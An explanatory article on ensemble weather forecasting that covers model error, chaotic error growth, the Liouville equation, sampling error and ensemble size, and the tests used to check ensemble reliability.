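# Ensemble forecasting in physical modelling: why forecasters run many models instead of computing one probability distribution

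## Physical forecasting models, their errors and the ensemble

Ensemble forecasting means running a physical model many times for the same place and period, each time with a slightly different starting state or version of the model, and judging from all the results what is likely to happen. A physical model here is a computer program that calculates a system's future from the laws of physics, such as those for the motion of air and the transfer of heat. Weather services have routinely issued ensemble forecasts since 1992. Forecasters of floods, air quality and seasonal climate use the same method, and climate scientists use a modified form of it.

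*Ensemble Forecasting* (Leutbecher and Palmer, 2007) describes the ultimate goal of ensemble forecasting as a quantitative prediction of the probability density of the atmosphere's future state, a function that assigns a likelihood to every state the atmosphere might be in. Weather services run a model fifty times instead of computing that function once. The reasons lie in what a weather model computes, how large it is and how it goes wrong.

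### How a model computes a forecast

Most of the examples here come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which is run jointly by a group of mainly European states. It issued its first operational forecast on 1 August 1979. According to ECMWF's history of its fifty years of modelling, those first forecasts were based on the premise that the atmosphere is a compressible fluid that obeys the Navier-Stokes equation (the law of motion for fluids) and the equations for sources and transfers of heat.

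Nobody can solve these equations exactly for the whole atmosphere, so the model holds a finite list of numbers, such as the temperature, wind and humidity at each point of a global grid. ECMWF's *Model structure* distinguishes the equations that link quantities at one moment, such as pressure, density, temperature and height, from those that give rates of change. In outline, the program takes the present values, works out how fast each is changing, and moves all of them forward by a short interval, the time step. It then repeats the process from the new values. ECMWF's ensemble model of 2007 had a time step of 1,800 seconds, so a ten-day forecast took 480 steps.

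The grids have become very large. ECMWF's 1979 model had 48 latitudes and 15 vertical levels. Its current model has points about 9 km apart and 137 levels. ESiWACE, a European project on weather and climate computing, counts 6,599,680 columns in the 9 km grid, which makes about 904 million cells. According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), describing one state of the model takes on the order of a billion values.

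Several separate clouds can still form inside a single grid cell 9 km across, and the model cannot represent them individually. Modellers therefore use parametrisations, which are simplified formulas that take the average conditions in a cell and give the mean effect of the small processes on those averages. ECMWF's model has parametrisations for convection (the rising of warm air that builds shower clouds), cloud, radiation, turbulence and exchanges with the surface, among others. They take up about 47% of the computing time of a medium-range forecast. Two cells with identical averages may contain different clouds, but a conventional parametrisation gives the same result for both.

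The calculation also needs an initial condition, which gives a value for every variable in every cell. Instruments alone cannot supply it, because observations have errors and cover the globe unevenly (ECMWF, *Fact sheet*). Forecasters fill the gaps with a short forecast started from the previous estimate, then adjust it towards the latest observations. This procedure is called data assimilation, and its result is called the analysis. ECMWF and most other global centres use a method that fits a run of the model to the short forecast and to all observations within a window of typically 6 to 12 hours (Bonavita and Lean, 2021, *4D-Var for numerical weather prediction*).

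To illustrate the principle with a single temperature, suppose the short forecast for a town is 10.0 °C, with a typical error of 1.0 °C, and a thermometer there reads 12.0 °C, with a typical error of 0.5 °C. If the two errors are independent, the best weighted average weights each value by one over the square of its typical error, which gives weights of 1 and 4. The estimate is (1 × 10.0 + 4 × 12.0) / 5 = 11.6 °C. Its typical error is √(1/5), or about 0.45 °C, which is smaller than that of either source but still not zero. The real procedure makes this kind of adjustment to the entire state of the model, including regions with hardly any instruments.

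The model computes one sequence of states from the analysis. The run is deterministic, meaning that the initial conditions uniquely determine the result (US National Centers for Environmental Prediction [NCEP], 1995). The output does not indicate how wrong it may be. A forecaster can add an error bar based on past forecasts, but for a given region, season and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is), that bar has the same width every day, whether the weather is settled or a storm is forming.

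The standard example of what can follow is the storm that struck southern England in October 1987, which the forecasts missed. A BBC presenter complained on air the next morning that the forecasters had failed to see it three hours ahead. Palmer argues in *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system* that even a correct warning that the day's forecast was likely to be poor would have been of little use, because users needed to know that hurricane-force gusts were possible.

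### Two sources of error

Leutbecher and Palmer divide the causes of forecast error into two kinds. Initial condition errors are the differences between the analysis and the true state of the atmosphere. Model errors come from the equations, the parametrisations and the numerical methods. Ensemble designers rely on this division, but Leutbecher and Palmer stress that the two kinds of error are inseparable for the real atmosphere.

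The reason lies in data assimilation. In the example of the town, suppose a fault in the model lowers the short forecast from 10.0 °C to 9.0 °C. The analysis then falls from 11.6 °C to 11.4 °C, so a fifth of the model's error enters the starting state of the next forecast. Where observations are scarce, the short forecast carries more weight and this share is larger. A better model therefore reduces both kinds of error, so their relative importance may hardly change as models improve. Researchers can know exactly how much each kind contributes only in idealised experiments, in which a second model stands in for the atmosphere.

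According to ECMWF, the designers of its first ensembles assumed that uncertainty in the starting state dominated. They had some evidence for this, since differences between two weather services' forecasts usually came from their analyses and less often from their models. NCEP made the same assumption in 1995 and treated its model as "perfect" for the purpose, although its guide warned that a systematic model error could push every run in the same wrong direction. By 2007 the runs in the three major operational ensembles were too close together after about five days. One possible explanation, according to Leutbecher and Palmer, is that the ensembles did not account adequately for model error.

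### How fast errors grow

A small error in the starting state matters because, in the atmosphere, it generally grows. Two almost identical states develop into quite different ones, a property known as sensitive dependence on initial conditions, or chaos.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz devised a way to measure how starting errors grow in a working forecast model without knowing the true state of the atmosphere. Yesterday's forecast for today differs slightly from today's analysis, and that difference can stand in for the unknown starting error. Running the model forward from both states shows how quickly the two forecasts separate. Because both runs use the same model, the separation comes only from the difference in starting states.

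Leutbecher and Palmer repeated the measurement with 180 cases from December 2005 to February 2006, using pairs of ECMWF forecasts started 12 hours apart. They compared the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, roughly 5.5 km up, north of 20°N. Maps of this height show the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. At first the differences doubled in about two days. After about 20 days they had nearly stopped growing, and two forecasts for the same day were almost as different as two atmospheric states drawn at random from the climatological record. In one pair from mid-February 2006, the maps were nearly the same at the start. After a week they disagreed clearly in some regions and still matched roughly in others, and after two weeks they had little in common beyond the usual contrast between low and high latitudes.

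Steady doubling every two days would multiply an error by 32 in ten days and by about 1,000 in twenty. Real growth slows well before that, because there is a limit to how much two states of the atmosphere can differ. With a two-day doubling time, halving the starting error through better observations gains about two days of useful forecast for the large-scale flow, and less for smaller features, which become unpredictable sooner.

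The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how much forecast error comes from the model and how much from error in the starting state. The actual forecast errors were larger than the differences between paired runs, and one can attribute the excess to the model. By this estimate, a large part of the total error came from growth of the starting error. Leutbecher and Palmer treat this result with caution, because the difference between a short forecast and an analysis may differ in character from the true error of an analysis.

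These figures are averages, and the rate of growth varies from day to day. Palmer explains why with a short piece of mathematics. Let X be the state of the atmosphere and let its equations of motion be dX/dt = F(X). A small error δX then changes according to

d(δX)/dt = (dF/dX) δX.

The atmosphere's equations are nonlinear, so the factor dF/dX depends on X, and errors grow differently in different weather. If F were linear, the factor would be constant. For example, if a single variable has F(X) = X², then dF/dX = 2X. A small error grows at a rate of 2 per unit of time when X is 1 and at a rate of 6 when X is 3, and it shrinks when X is −1. Palmer shows the same effect with a three-variable model that Lorenz published in 1963. A small cluster of starting points stays compact if it starts in some regions but scatters explosively if it starts in others.

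The limit of about two weeks on detailed weather forecasts is therefore also an average, and an individual forecast can fail within a day or two. A finer grid does not fix this, and Palmer suspects it may even make the problem worse, because the model then resolves the instability more fully.

### Members, spread and counting

A forecaster can run an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same time and place that differ in their starting states, inputs or models. Each forecast is called a member and describes one complete possible course of events.

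An ECMWF article on thirty years of ensembles includes a chart for 26 September 2022, with a lead time of four days, that gives the probability of more than 25 mm of rain in 24 hours. The ensemble then had 51 members, each with its own rainfall at every grid point. The simplest way to obtain such a probability is to count the members above the threshold and divide by the total. In 1995, NCEP defined it as the percentage of its 17 forecasts that met the criterion.

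Suppose five ensemble members forecast 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 mm of rain for one town. Two of the five exceed 25 mm, so the probability of a wet day, in ECMWF's sense, is 40%. The ensemble mean is 20 mm, and the members deviate from it by −16, −8, 0, 8 and 16 mm. The squares of these deviations average 128 mm², and the square root of that, 11.3 mm, is the spread, or the standard deviation of the members around their mean. Someone who received only the mean would conclude that the day would stay below 25 mm and would not know about the 40% chance of exceeding it.

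Estimating a probability by counting ensemble members has limits. With 51 members, each one contributes just under two percentage points, so a real chance of 1% will often appear as zero. The count also treats all members as equally likely. A 40% figure for rain means only that 40% of the model runs produced rain, and forecasters have to check against observations whether it rains on 40% of such occasions.

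The spread of an ensemble changes with the weather, unlike the fixed error bar of a single run. *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Barkmeijer, Buizza and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with ensemble forecasts of London temperatures for 26 June in 1994 and 1995, one of which spreads out far more than the other. For Hurricane Katrina, the ensemble started at 00 UTC on 26 August 2005, 84 hours before landfall near New Orleans, contained widely scattered tracks. The tracks in the next ensemble, twelve hours later, were much closer together, and the hurricane followed a path near the most common one.

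### From single forecasts to ensembles

Doubts about single forecasts are almost as old as computer forecasting. *Roots of ensemble forecasting* (Lewis, 2005) identifies Eric Eady as the first meteorologist to object, in the early 1950s, to forecasts that ignored uncertainty in the starting state. According to *Historical Review* (Tribbia, 2017), Philip Thompson noticed that forecasts were poorer whenever the observations from one ship, Ship P, failed to arrive. In 1957 Thompson estimated that a forecast more than about a week ahead could be no better than a random guess, and in 1969 Lorenz put the limit at about two weeks. Edward Epstein proposed in 1969 to forecast averages and variances directly, and in 1974 Cecil Leith suggested the more practical approach of running an ordinary model a modest number of times.

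Routine use took longer. The UK Met Office began a monthly ensemble of seven runs in November 1985, which Palmer believes was the first in real time. At about the same time, the Dutch meteorologist Henk Tennekes argued at ECMWF that "no forecast is complete without a forecast of forecast skill", while others wanted to use the computing time to improve the single forecast until its occasional failures disappeared. ECMWF produced its first operational ensemble on 24 November 1992, with 33 members on a grid of about 210 km, three times a week and up to ten days ahead. NCEP started at around the same time, and Canada followed in 1995 (Buizza, 2018, *Introduction to the special issue on “25 years of ensemble forecasting”*). ECMWF now runs 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed control twice a day, up to 15 days ahead. Its upgrade of 12 May 2026 ended the duplication between the old single forecast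 and the control run, so the single forecast is now only one member of the ensemble (ECMWF, 2026).

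## Why the forecast distribution is sampled instead of computed

The equation for the probability density that forecasters want is much older than weather models, but nobody can solve it for a model of realistic size. This is the main reason weather services run ensembles. It is not a complete explanation, because other ways to express uncertainty need less computation than fifty model runs, and it is not obvious how fifty runs can give useful information about a system with a billion variables.

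### Carrying a whole distribution forward

Suppose a forecaster describes the uncertain starting state by a probability density ρ, which is high for states close to the analysis and low for states far from it. Each of those states changes according to the model's equations, dX/dt = F(X), and the density changes with them. Ehrendorfer, in *The Liouville Equation in Atmospheric Predictability*, derives the equation for this change from one requirement, that model runs neither appear nor vanish along the way:

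∂ρ/∂t + Σₖ ∂(ρFₖ)/∂Xₖ = 0.

Here Xₖ is one of the model's N variables, such as the temperature in one grid cell, and Fₖ is the rate at which the model changes it. The first term is the rate at which the density changes at a fixed state. The product ρFₖ is the flow of probability past that state in the direction of variable k. The derivatives of these flows, summed over all N variables, give the net flow of probability out of the state. Because the right-hand side is zero, probability can only move between neighbouring states, and the total stays at 1. The equation for conservation of mass in a moving fluid has the same form.

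The equation is named after the French mathematician Joseph Liouville, who published the underlying result in 1838. According to *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate* (Palmer, 1999), Gleeson and Epstein introduced it to meteorology in the 1960s.

The Liouville equation is linear in ρ even when the model itself is nonlinear, and it has a formal solution. To find the density at state X and time t, one traces the model back to the state Ξ from which a run would have reached X. One then takes the initial density ρ₀ at Ξ and divides it by the factor J by which the model has stretched the space around that run:

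ρ(X, t) = ρ₀(Ξ) / |J|.

The density therefore falls where neighbouring runs move apart and rises where they converge.

All this assumes a deterministic model. Some models also contain random terms, which represent processes that the model cannot resolve. For one variable with dX/dt = F(X) + η(t), where η is random noise with mean zero, strength Γ and no memory from one moment to the next, the density obeys the Fokker-Planck equation:

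∂ρ/∂t + ∂/∂X [Fρ − (Γ/2) ∂ρ/∂X] = 0.

The extra term acts like diffusion and moves probability from dense regions to sparse ones, much as heat spreads along a metal bar. Ehrendorfer (1997), in *Predicting the uncertainty of numerical weather forecasts*, considers the extension simple in concept but thinks it is harder to find random terms that describe a real model's errors.

### A forecast with two possible outcomes

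Ehrendorfer solves the Liouville equation for a model with a single variable, dx/dt = x − x³. The variable stops changing at −1, 0 and +1. The state 0 is unstable, like a marble balanced on a ridge between two valleys, so every positive start leads to +1 and every negative start to −1. For this model the equation becomes

∂ρ/∂t + (x − x³) ∂ρ/∂x = −(1 − 3x²) ρ.

Suppose the starting state has a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Zero is half a standard deviation below the mean, so 69% of the starting probability is above zero and 31% below.

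At x = 0 the flow is zero and the equation reduces to ∂ρ/∂t = −ρ, so the density there falls from 3.52 to 0.48 after two units of time. At x = 0.5 the density after the same time comes from the formal solution. A run that reaches 0.5 after two units started at 0.078, where the initial density was 3.84. The model has stretched the gaps between that run and its neighbours by a factor of 4.84, so the density is 3.84 / 4.84 = 0.79. Eventually almost all the probability collects in two narrow peaks, with 69% at +1 and 31% at −1.

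A single run from the best estimate, 0.05, reaches 0.13 after one unit of time, 0.35 after two and 0.94 after four, then settles at +1. It does not show the 31% chance of settling at −1 instead. The mean of the distribution tends to 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × (−1) = 0.38, but no run settles at that value.

Random noise would let runs cross from one resting state to the other. Because the model is symmetric, the split between the two states would slowly approach 50/50 whatever the starting state. Weather forecasts likewise drift towards the climatological distribution at long lead times.

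### Too many dimensions

A computer can solve the one-variable equation by dividing the range of x into, say, ten intervals and tracking the probability in each. Two variables with ten intervals each need 100 cells, three need 1,000, and N variables need 10 to the power N. Leutbecher and Palmer call a numerical solution impractical for as few as 100 variables, and weather models at the time had between a million and a hundred million. ECMWF's present model has about a billion. Even with only two intervals per variable, the number of cells would have about 300 million digits, so faster computers will not solve the problem.

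The formal solution needs no grid, but it gives the density of only one complete state of the atmosphere at a time, which forecasters can't use directly. To find the probability of more than 25 mm of rain in a town, they would have to integrate the density over every atmospheric state with that much rain there. A random sample avoids this integral because ensemble members fall in each region of the state space in proportion to its probability. Ehrendorfer notes in the 1997 review that sampling closely resembles evaluating the formal solution at many separate points.

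Even an exactly computed forecast distribution would not be fully accurate. Palmer points out that forecasters do not know the initial density well. In the two-outcome example, moving the starting mean from 0.05 to 0.10 changes the final split from 69/31 to 84/16. The solution would also describe how uncertainty develops in the model, which differs from how it develops in the atmosphere. Both problems affect ensembles just as much, so they do not favour sampling, but they make high numerical precision less valuable.

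### Forecasting only means and covariances

Epstein took a shortcut in *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969) by deriving equations for the main features of the density: the mean and variance of each variable, and the covariances, which measure how pairs of variables vary together. Forecasters solve these equations once instead of running the model repeatedly.

Ehrendorfer shows where the difficulty lies with a one-variable model, dX/dt = aX² + bX + c. Averaging over the distribution gives, for the mean μ and the variance σ²,

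dμ/dt = aμ² + bμ + c + aσ²

dσ²/dt = 4aμσ² + 2bσ² + 2aE(X − μ)³.

The mean does not follow the model's own equation because of the last term in the first line. For example, with a = 1, b = c = 0, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a run started from the mean initially rises at a rate of 1.00, while the true mean rises at 1.04. The equation for the variance contains the third moment, E(X − μ)³, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The equation for the third moment contains the fourth, and so on without end. To get a finite set of equations, forecasters have to make an assumption about the higher moments, called a closure.

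A closure can fail badly. Suppose a forecaster assumes in the two-outcome example that the distribution always stays Gaussian. The equations are then

dμ/dt = μ − μ³ − 3μσ²

dσ²/dt = 2σ²(1 − 3μ² − 3σ²).

From the same start as before, they lead to a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, so the forecast is +1 with certainty, as in the single run. The true mean is 0.38 and the true variance is 0.85. Even a bell curve drawn from the correct mean and variance would be misleading, because it would give a 38% chance of a final state between −0.5 and 0.5, where no run ends.

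The number of equations is another obstacle. A model with N variables needs equations for N means and N(N + 1)/2 variances and covariances. The total is 9 equations for 3 variables, 5,150 for 100 variables and about 500 billion for a million. If each equation takes as much computing to solve as one of the model's own, the million-variable case needs as much computing as about 500,000 ordinary runs.

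Epstein tried the method on a small set of equations and obtained much smaller mean squared errors than with single forecasts, but it needed considerably more calculation. *Application of Stochastic Dynamic Prediction to Real Data* (1977) extended it to atmospheric data with a closure that discards the third moments. According to Ehrendorfer, Thompson later found a closed set of equations for the variances in a simple model of large-scale flow, and it was accurate enough over short periods. *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction* (Lewis, 2014) compares both Epstein's method and sampling with the exact Liouville solution for a small nonlinear system, and treats both as approximations.

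Fleming (2014), in *Closure of the Stochastic Dynamic Equations*, regards sampling as an approximation to Epstein's method, which in effect starts from an infinite ensemble. This is a fair description of the starting state, but once the forecast begins, the closure introduces an error of its own that adding members cannot reduce.

### Drawing a sample

Leith's alternative, the Monte Carlo method, was to draw starting states at random from the initial density and run the ordinary model from each. The results are random draws from the later density, however many peaks it has and however lopsided it is, and no closure is needed.

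Its accuracy follows from elementary statistics. Suppose an event has a true probability p and the ensemble has n independent members. Each member either shows the event or does not, and the share of members that show it has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For the 31% chance of ending at −1, 50 members give a standard error of √(0.31 × 0.69 / 50) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. The formula does not include the number of variables, so 50 members estimate a 31% probability equally well in a model with one variable or a billion, provided that the members are fair draws from the right distribution.

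| Members | Standard error for a 31% event (points) | Standard error for a 1% event (points) | Chance that no member shows the 1% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6 | 3.1 | 90% |
| 50 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 61% |
| 200 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.3 | below 0.01% |

The drawback of sampling is that halving the error takes four times as many members. Tempest, Craig and Brehmer (2023) checked this rule in *Convergence of forecast distributions in a 100,000-member idealised convective-scale ensemble*. They used a simplified model of shower clouds along a line, whose only variables are wind, fluid height and rain, and which needs little enough computation to run 100,000 times. They repeatedly drew smaller ensembles from the large one and measured how much the estimates varied. For the mean, the variance, the measures of shape and several quantiles, the sampling error shrank in proportion to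 1/√n once the number of members, n, was large enough.

The number of members a forecaster needs depends on the purpose, and a few are enough for the ensemble mean. If the members and the true state are all draws from one distribution with variance σ², the mean of n members has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/n). One member gives 2σ², eight give 1.125σ² and fifty give 1.02σ², so eight members achieve seven-eighths of the possible improvement over a single member. *Demonstrating the value of larger ensembles in forecasting physical systems* (2016) recounts that Leith found eight members nearly optimal for this purpose. Leith (1974) attributes much of the improvement to filtering, because averaging damps small features that the model cannot predict and keeps the more predictable large ones. In Leith's calculations, wind forecasts improved considerably at lead times of two to five days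 when observations were about as detailed as those of the time.

Estimating probabilities is more demanding, and researchers disagree about how much more. Leutbecher's *How many ensemble members are desirable?* uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the squared distance between the cumulative distributions of the forecast and the outcome over all thresholds. Lower scores are better. For an ensemble of n members whose probabilities match the observed frequencies, the CRPS is also 1 + 1/n times its limit for an infinitely large ensemble. Increasing the ensemble from 50 members to 100 improves the score by only 1%, and reducing it from 50 to 20 worsens the score by 3%. ECMWF ensembles with up to 200 members follow this rule reasonably well for upper-air variables outside the tropics.

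*Demonstrating the value of larger ensembles in forecasting physical systems* instead uses a logarithmic score, based on the probability density the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and expresses the result as the return on a series of bets. Doubling the ensemble raised the return by at least 1% at every size up to 128 members when the true distribution was a bell curve, and by at least 2% when it had two peaks. In forecasts of chaotic equations and of a real electronic circuit, skill at some lead times was still rising between 128 and 256 members. These systems are far simpler than the atmosphere, and model error will eventually limit the gain. Still, the results show that an ensemble sized to estimate the mean can be much too small for a probability forecast.

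### One run with past errors attached

A forecaster can also run the model once and add the errors of past forecasts to its output to get a probability distribution. *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts* (Roulston, 2005) reports that Anders Ångström made probabilistic frost forecasts this way in the 1920s. The method takes almost no computation beyond the single run. Unlike an ensemble that varies only the starting state, it also accounts for faults in the model, because past errors include their effects.

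Its weakness is that the error bar does not change with the weather. Suppose that in the two-outcome example the best estimate of the starting state is 0.05 on half of all days and 0.30 on the rest, always with a standard deviation of 0.1. The single run always ends at +1, which is wrong on 31% of the days with an estimate of 0.05 and on about 0.1% of the days with an estimate of 0.30. Using past errors, the forecaster would attach a failure rate of about 15% to every forecast, which is correct on average but misleading on each individual day. Sorting past cases by season or type of weather helps, but Roulston warns that the groups soon become too small.

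Roulston compared the two methods using ECMWF forecasts for North America in 2004, at lead times of four, seven and ten days. One predictor of the forecast error was the spread of the ensemble, and the other was the average error of the unperturbed run at the same place over the latest 30 forecasts whose outcomes were already known. For the height of the 500 hPa surface and the temperature near the ground, past errors explained between 3.5% and 6.2% of the variation over time in the size of the error at a given place, while the ensemble spread explained between 10.8% and 15.9%.

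No method could bring either of these low figures close to 100%, because the spread predicts only the range an error is likely to fall in, not its exact size. If errors are Gaussian and their true standard deviation varies by 30% around its average, even perfect knowledge of that standard deviation would explain only about 13% of the variation in error size.

The method based on past errors, which needs little computation, did better when differences between places were also counted. For temperature four days ahead, past errors then explained 13.1% of the variation and the spread explained 14.7%. Past errors are therefore quite a good guide to which places are hard to forecast, but a much weaker guide to which days are. The spread, past errors and the local steepness of the temperature field together explained 20.7%, so past errors remain useful even to a forecaster who has an ensemble.

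Other researchers used regression to try to predict the skill of a single forecast, for example from features of the starting state. Ehrendorfer reports that their results clearly showed the limits of such methods.

### Outcomes that occur together

The comparison so far covers one quantity at one place, but many decisions depend on several quantities at once. For those decisions, even accurate separate probabilities for each quantity are not enough.

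Suppose two tributaries meet above a town, each has a 30% chance of flooding, and the town floods only if both do. These two forecasts don't determine the chance that both flood, which could be anything from 0% to 30%. If a broad band of rain is approaching, it may soak both valleys or miss both, and the chance that both flood is then close to 30%. If a single narrow storm will strike one valley or the other, the chance is close to 0%. If the two floods are independent, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

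Forecasters can estimate the probability that two tributaries will both flood by counting the ensemble members in which both do. Suppose there are ten members, and each tributary floods in three of them. The estimated joint probability is 30% if both flood in the same three members, and zero if no member has both floods. The count works because each member simulates one consistent course of events, in which the rain in both valleys comes from the same storm.

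Roulston gives the example of a power company that supplies two large cities. Suppose the temperature forecast for each city has a typical error of 2 °C and demand depends on the sum of the two temperatures. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the sum is 2.8 °C. With a correlation of +0.8 it is 3.8 °C, because when one city is colder than forecast, the other usually is too. With a correlation of −0.8 it is 1.3 °C, because the errors largely cancel.

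Roulston also tested how well each method predicted such joint errors, using 1,000 random pairs of places. For the 500 hPa height, the ensemble explained 7.9% to 22.8% of the variation in the product of the two errors, depending on lead time, while past errors explained 2.5% to 5.0%. For temperature, the ensemble explained 4.8% to 15.2% and past errors 2.9% to 4.1%. Past errors were particularly bad at predicting strong negative correlations, which seem to depend on the weather of the day and disappear in a 30-day average.

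A forecaster could in principle publish a joint distribution for the places that matter. For 20 river gauges that each either flood or do not, the distribution would need a probability for each of 2²⁰ (more than a million) combinations, and it would still not cover the order or duration of the floods. With an ensemble of 50 members, users can answer questions that they think of later. For example, hydrologists can feed each member's rainfall into a river model and count the resulting floods. A neural network that gives a separate distribution for each place cannot be used this way, because its output does not include how the places are related. Statistical corrections made place by place can also destroy these relationships, which forecasters then have to restore.

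Joint probabilities have sampling error too. With 50 members, an estimate of 9% has a standard error of 4 points.

### Fifty members and a billion variables

One objection to sampling is that 50 members represent the full probability density very incompletely when the space has a billion dimensions. The members vary around their mean in at most 49 independent directions, so they show no uncertainty in any direction perpendicular to all of those.

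Forecast users, however, do not need the full density. They want to know about the rain in a town, the wind at an airport or the flow of a river, and each question reduces the billion variables to one number or a few. The formula for the standard error applies to each answer, however many variables affect it. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters can show how an election stands, even though it cannot cover all the ways in which people differ.

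Errors grow in only some directions in the space of possible states. Ehrendorfer illustrates this with a three-variable model of the atmosphere that Lorenz published in 1984. The initial density is a round cloud of states, which soon stretches rapidly along one direction and shrinks along others, and later bends. Leutbecher and Palmer cite an estimate that in an atmospheric model with 1,449 variables, small errors grow in the long run in about 100 directions, or 7% of the total.

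This reply is weaker because 100 directions are still more than 49, and a modern weather model has far more variables. The picture of a stretched cloud also holds only for a limited time, which Palmer puts at about one or two days for weather systems 1,000 km across. In *Exploring the limits of ensemble forecasting via solutions of the Liouville equation*, Hermoso, Homar and Yano (2020) solved the equation for particular cases of two simplified models of fluid flow and found that the densities can vary greatly. They think this challenges the usual interpretation of small ensembles. The case for 50 members therefore depends mainly on the kind of question users ask.

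Fifty members are too few for some questions. Estimating a 31% probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 220 members, and estimating a 1% probability with the same relative accuracy takes about 9,900.

Extreme quantiles have the same problem. Tempest and colleagues use a standard formula for the sampling error of an estimated quantile:

(1/√n) × √(p(1 − p)) / f(q).

Here p is the level of the quantile, such as 0.99, q is the quantile, and f(q) is the density there. In the tail of a distribution f(q) is small, so the error is large. For a bell curve, the sampling error of the 99th percentile is about three times that of the median, so estimating it equally accurately takes about nine times as many members. In the 100,000-member experiment, the errors of statistics that depend on rare events followed the 1/√n rule only at larger ensemble sizes.

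Tempest and colleagues give the example of a measure of hurricane damage that depends strongly on the highest winds. An ensemble of 100 members could not represent that part of the wind distribution adequately, but 1,000 members did much better.

Leutbecher likewise finds that scores for quantiles in the tail are considerably more sensitive to the number of members than the CRPS is. This matters most to people whose protection costs little compared with the possible loss. If a precaution costs 2 and prevents a loss of 100, it pays on average once the probability of that loss exceeds 2%, which corresponds to one member of a 50-member ensemble.

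ECMWF has run 50 perturbed members since December 1996, and Leutbecher (2017) asks "Why 50?" in *Ensemble size*. Part of the answer is that running more members leaves less computing time for a finer grid. Tempest and colleagues cite two studies of this trade-off, one of a global system and one of a regional one. In both, either more members or a finer grid could help more, depending on factors such as the lead time and the quantity being forecast.

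## What makes a set of members a fair sample

The sampling errors in the previous section apply only if the members are fair draws from the right distribution. Forecasters cannot check this for a single forecast, because it has only one outcome, which is compatible with many distributions. They can check it across a large number of forecasts, but first they need an exact definition of a fair sample.

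### The outcome as one more member

Leutbecher and Palmer call an ensemble perfect if the true state and all the members are independent draws from the same distribution. Bröcker and Kantz (2011) state the condition more formally in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*. Let θ be the state of the forecasting system on a given day, and let F_θ be the distribution from which it draws members in that state. The system is reliable if, given θ, the outcome X₀ and the members X₁, …, X_M are independent and all have the distribution F_θ. Someone given the M + 1 values without labels could then do no better than guess which one was the outcome.

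Less precise descriptions of a good ensemble leave out part of this condition. Suppose tomorrow's noon temperature in a town follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C.

The Met Office's *Understanding ensemble forecasting* describes each member as equally likely, and estimates a 25% chance of more than 5 mm of rain when 6 of 24 members exceed that amount. Equal likelihood justifies giving every member the same weight, but the 25% estimate also requires the outcome to come from the same distribution as the members. If all 24 members came from a bell curve around 13 °C and the outcome came from a different distribution, the members would still be equally likely, but nearly all the probabilities counted from them would be wrong. The Met Office adds that ensembles cannot represent probability perfectly and that it calibrates them against past performance.

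The outcome falls outside the range of a fair sample's members at a known rate. Members spaced evenly from −10 °C to 30 °C would almost always bracket the outcome, but they would give a large chance of frost on a day when there is almost none. A fair sample also needs more than an accurate mean. If every member lay within 0.1 °C of 10 °C, the ensemble mean would be as good as a forecast can be, but the ensemble would give no chance of more than 12 °C, where the true chance is 16%.

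Independence holds only within one day's forecast. Over a whole year, members and outcomes are strongly correlated, because both are high in summer and low in winter. Bröcker and Kantz therefore propose a weaker condition called exchangeability, which requires only that swapping any of the values leaves their joint probability unchanged. Balls drawn from an urn without replacement meet this condition. Each draw changes the odds for the next, so the draws are not independent, but every order of the same colours is equally likely.

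### Two consequences

The first consequence concerns the size of the error. Let the day's distribution have mean μ and variance σ². The error of the ensemble mean X̄ is

X₀ − X̄ = (X₀ − μ) − (X̄ − μ).

The two parts are independent, so their variances add. The first has variance σ². The second is the mean of M draws, so it has variance σ²/M. The average squared error is therefore (1 + 1/M)σ², the formula given without proof in the previous section.

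The forecaster does not know σ² and has to estimate it from the members. Members lie a little closer to their own mean than to μ, so the squared spread averages only (1 − 1/M)σ². Dividing one result by the other gives

average squared error = (M + 1)/(M − 1) × average squared spread.

The five rainfall forecasts in the first section had a squared spread of 128 mm². Over many such days, a fair ensemble would have an average squared error of 1.5 × 128 = 192 mm², or a typical error of 13.9 mm against a spread of 11.3 mm. With 50 members, the typical error would exceed the spread by only 2%.

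The other consequence is that if the outcome and the M members are sorted together, the outcome has a probability of 1/(M + 1) of taking any particular place, or rank, because all orders of the M + 1 values are equally likely. With 50 members, it has a 1 in 51 chance of falling below all of them and the same chance of falling above all of them, so it should lie outside their range 3.9% of the time. With five members, it should do so 2 times in 6, or 33% of the time. Both consequences also hold for members that are merely exchangeable with the outcome, provided that the estimate of the variance allows for the number of members.

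### Comparing spread, error and rank

Average spread can match average error over a season even if the spread is too large on some days and too small on others. A stricter test is to group the forecasts by spread and compare average spread with average error within each group. Leutbecher and Palmer did this for 89 ECMWF ensembles from February to April 2006, using the height of the 500 hPa surface between 35°N and 65°N. They divided 192,240 pairs of spread and error into 20 equal groups. For forecasts five and ten days ahead, the spread predicted each group's average error fairly accurately. For forecasts two days ahead, the spread varied too much, so it overestimated the error in groups with large spread and underestimated it in groups with small spread.

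Five days ahead, the typical error in the group with the largest spread was about 4.5 times that in the group with the smallest. Part of this difference arose because some regions are always harder to forecast. After Leutbecher and Palmer removed the average differences between places, the ratio was still about 2.7, so the ensemble's spread also distinguished days that were easy to forecast from days that were hard.

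For the other test, forecasters record where the outcome ranks among the members of each forecast and plot how often each rank occurs. A fair ensemble gives a roughly flat rank histogram. If the members are too close together, the outcome falls outside their range too often and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too far apart, it has a hump in the middle, and if they are systematically too high or too low, it slopes.

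Because of random variation, even a perfectly reliable system does not produce an exactly flat histogram (*Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, 2018). With 51 ranks and 510 independent forecasts, each rank should occur ten times on average, give or take about three. Forecasts for neighbouring days or places resemble one another, so they contain less information than the same number of independent forecasts.

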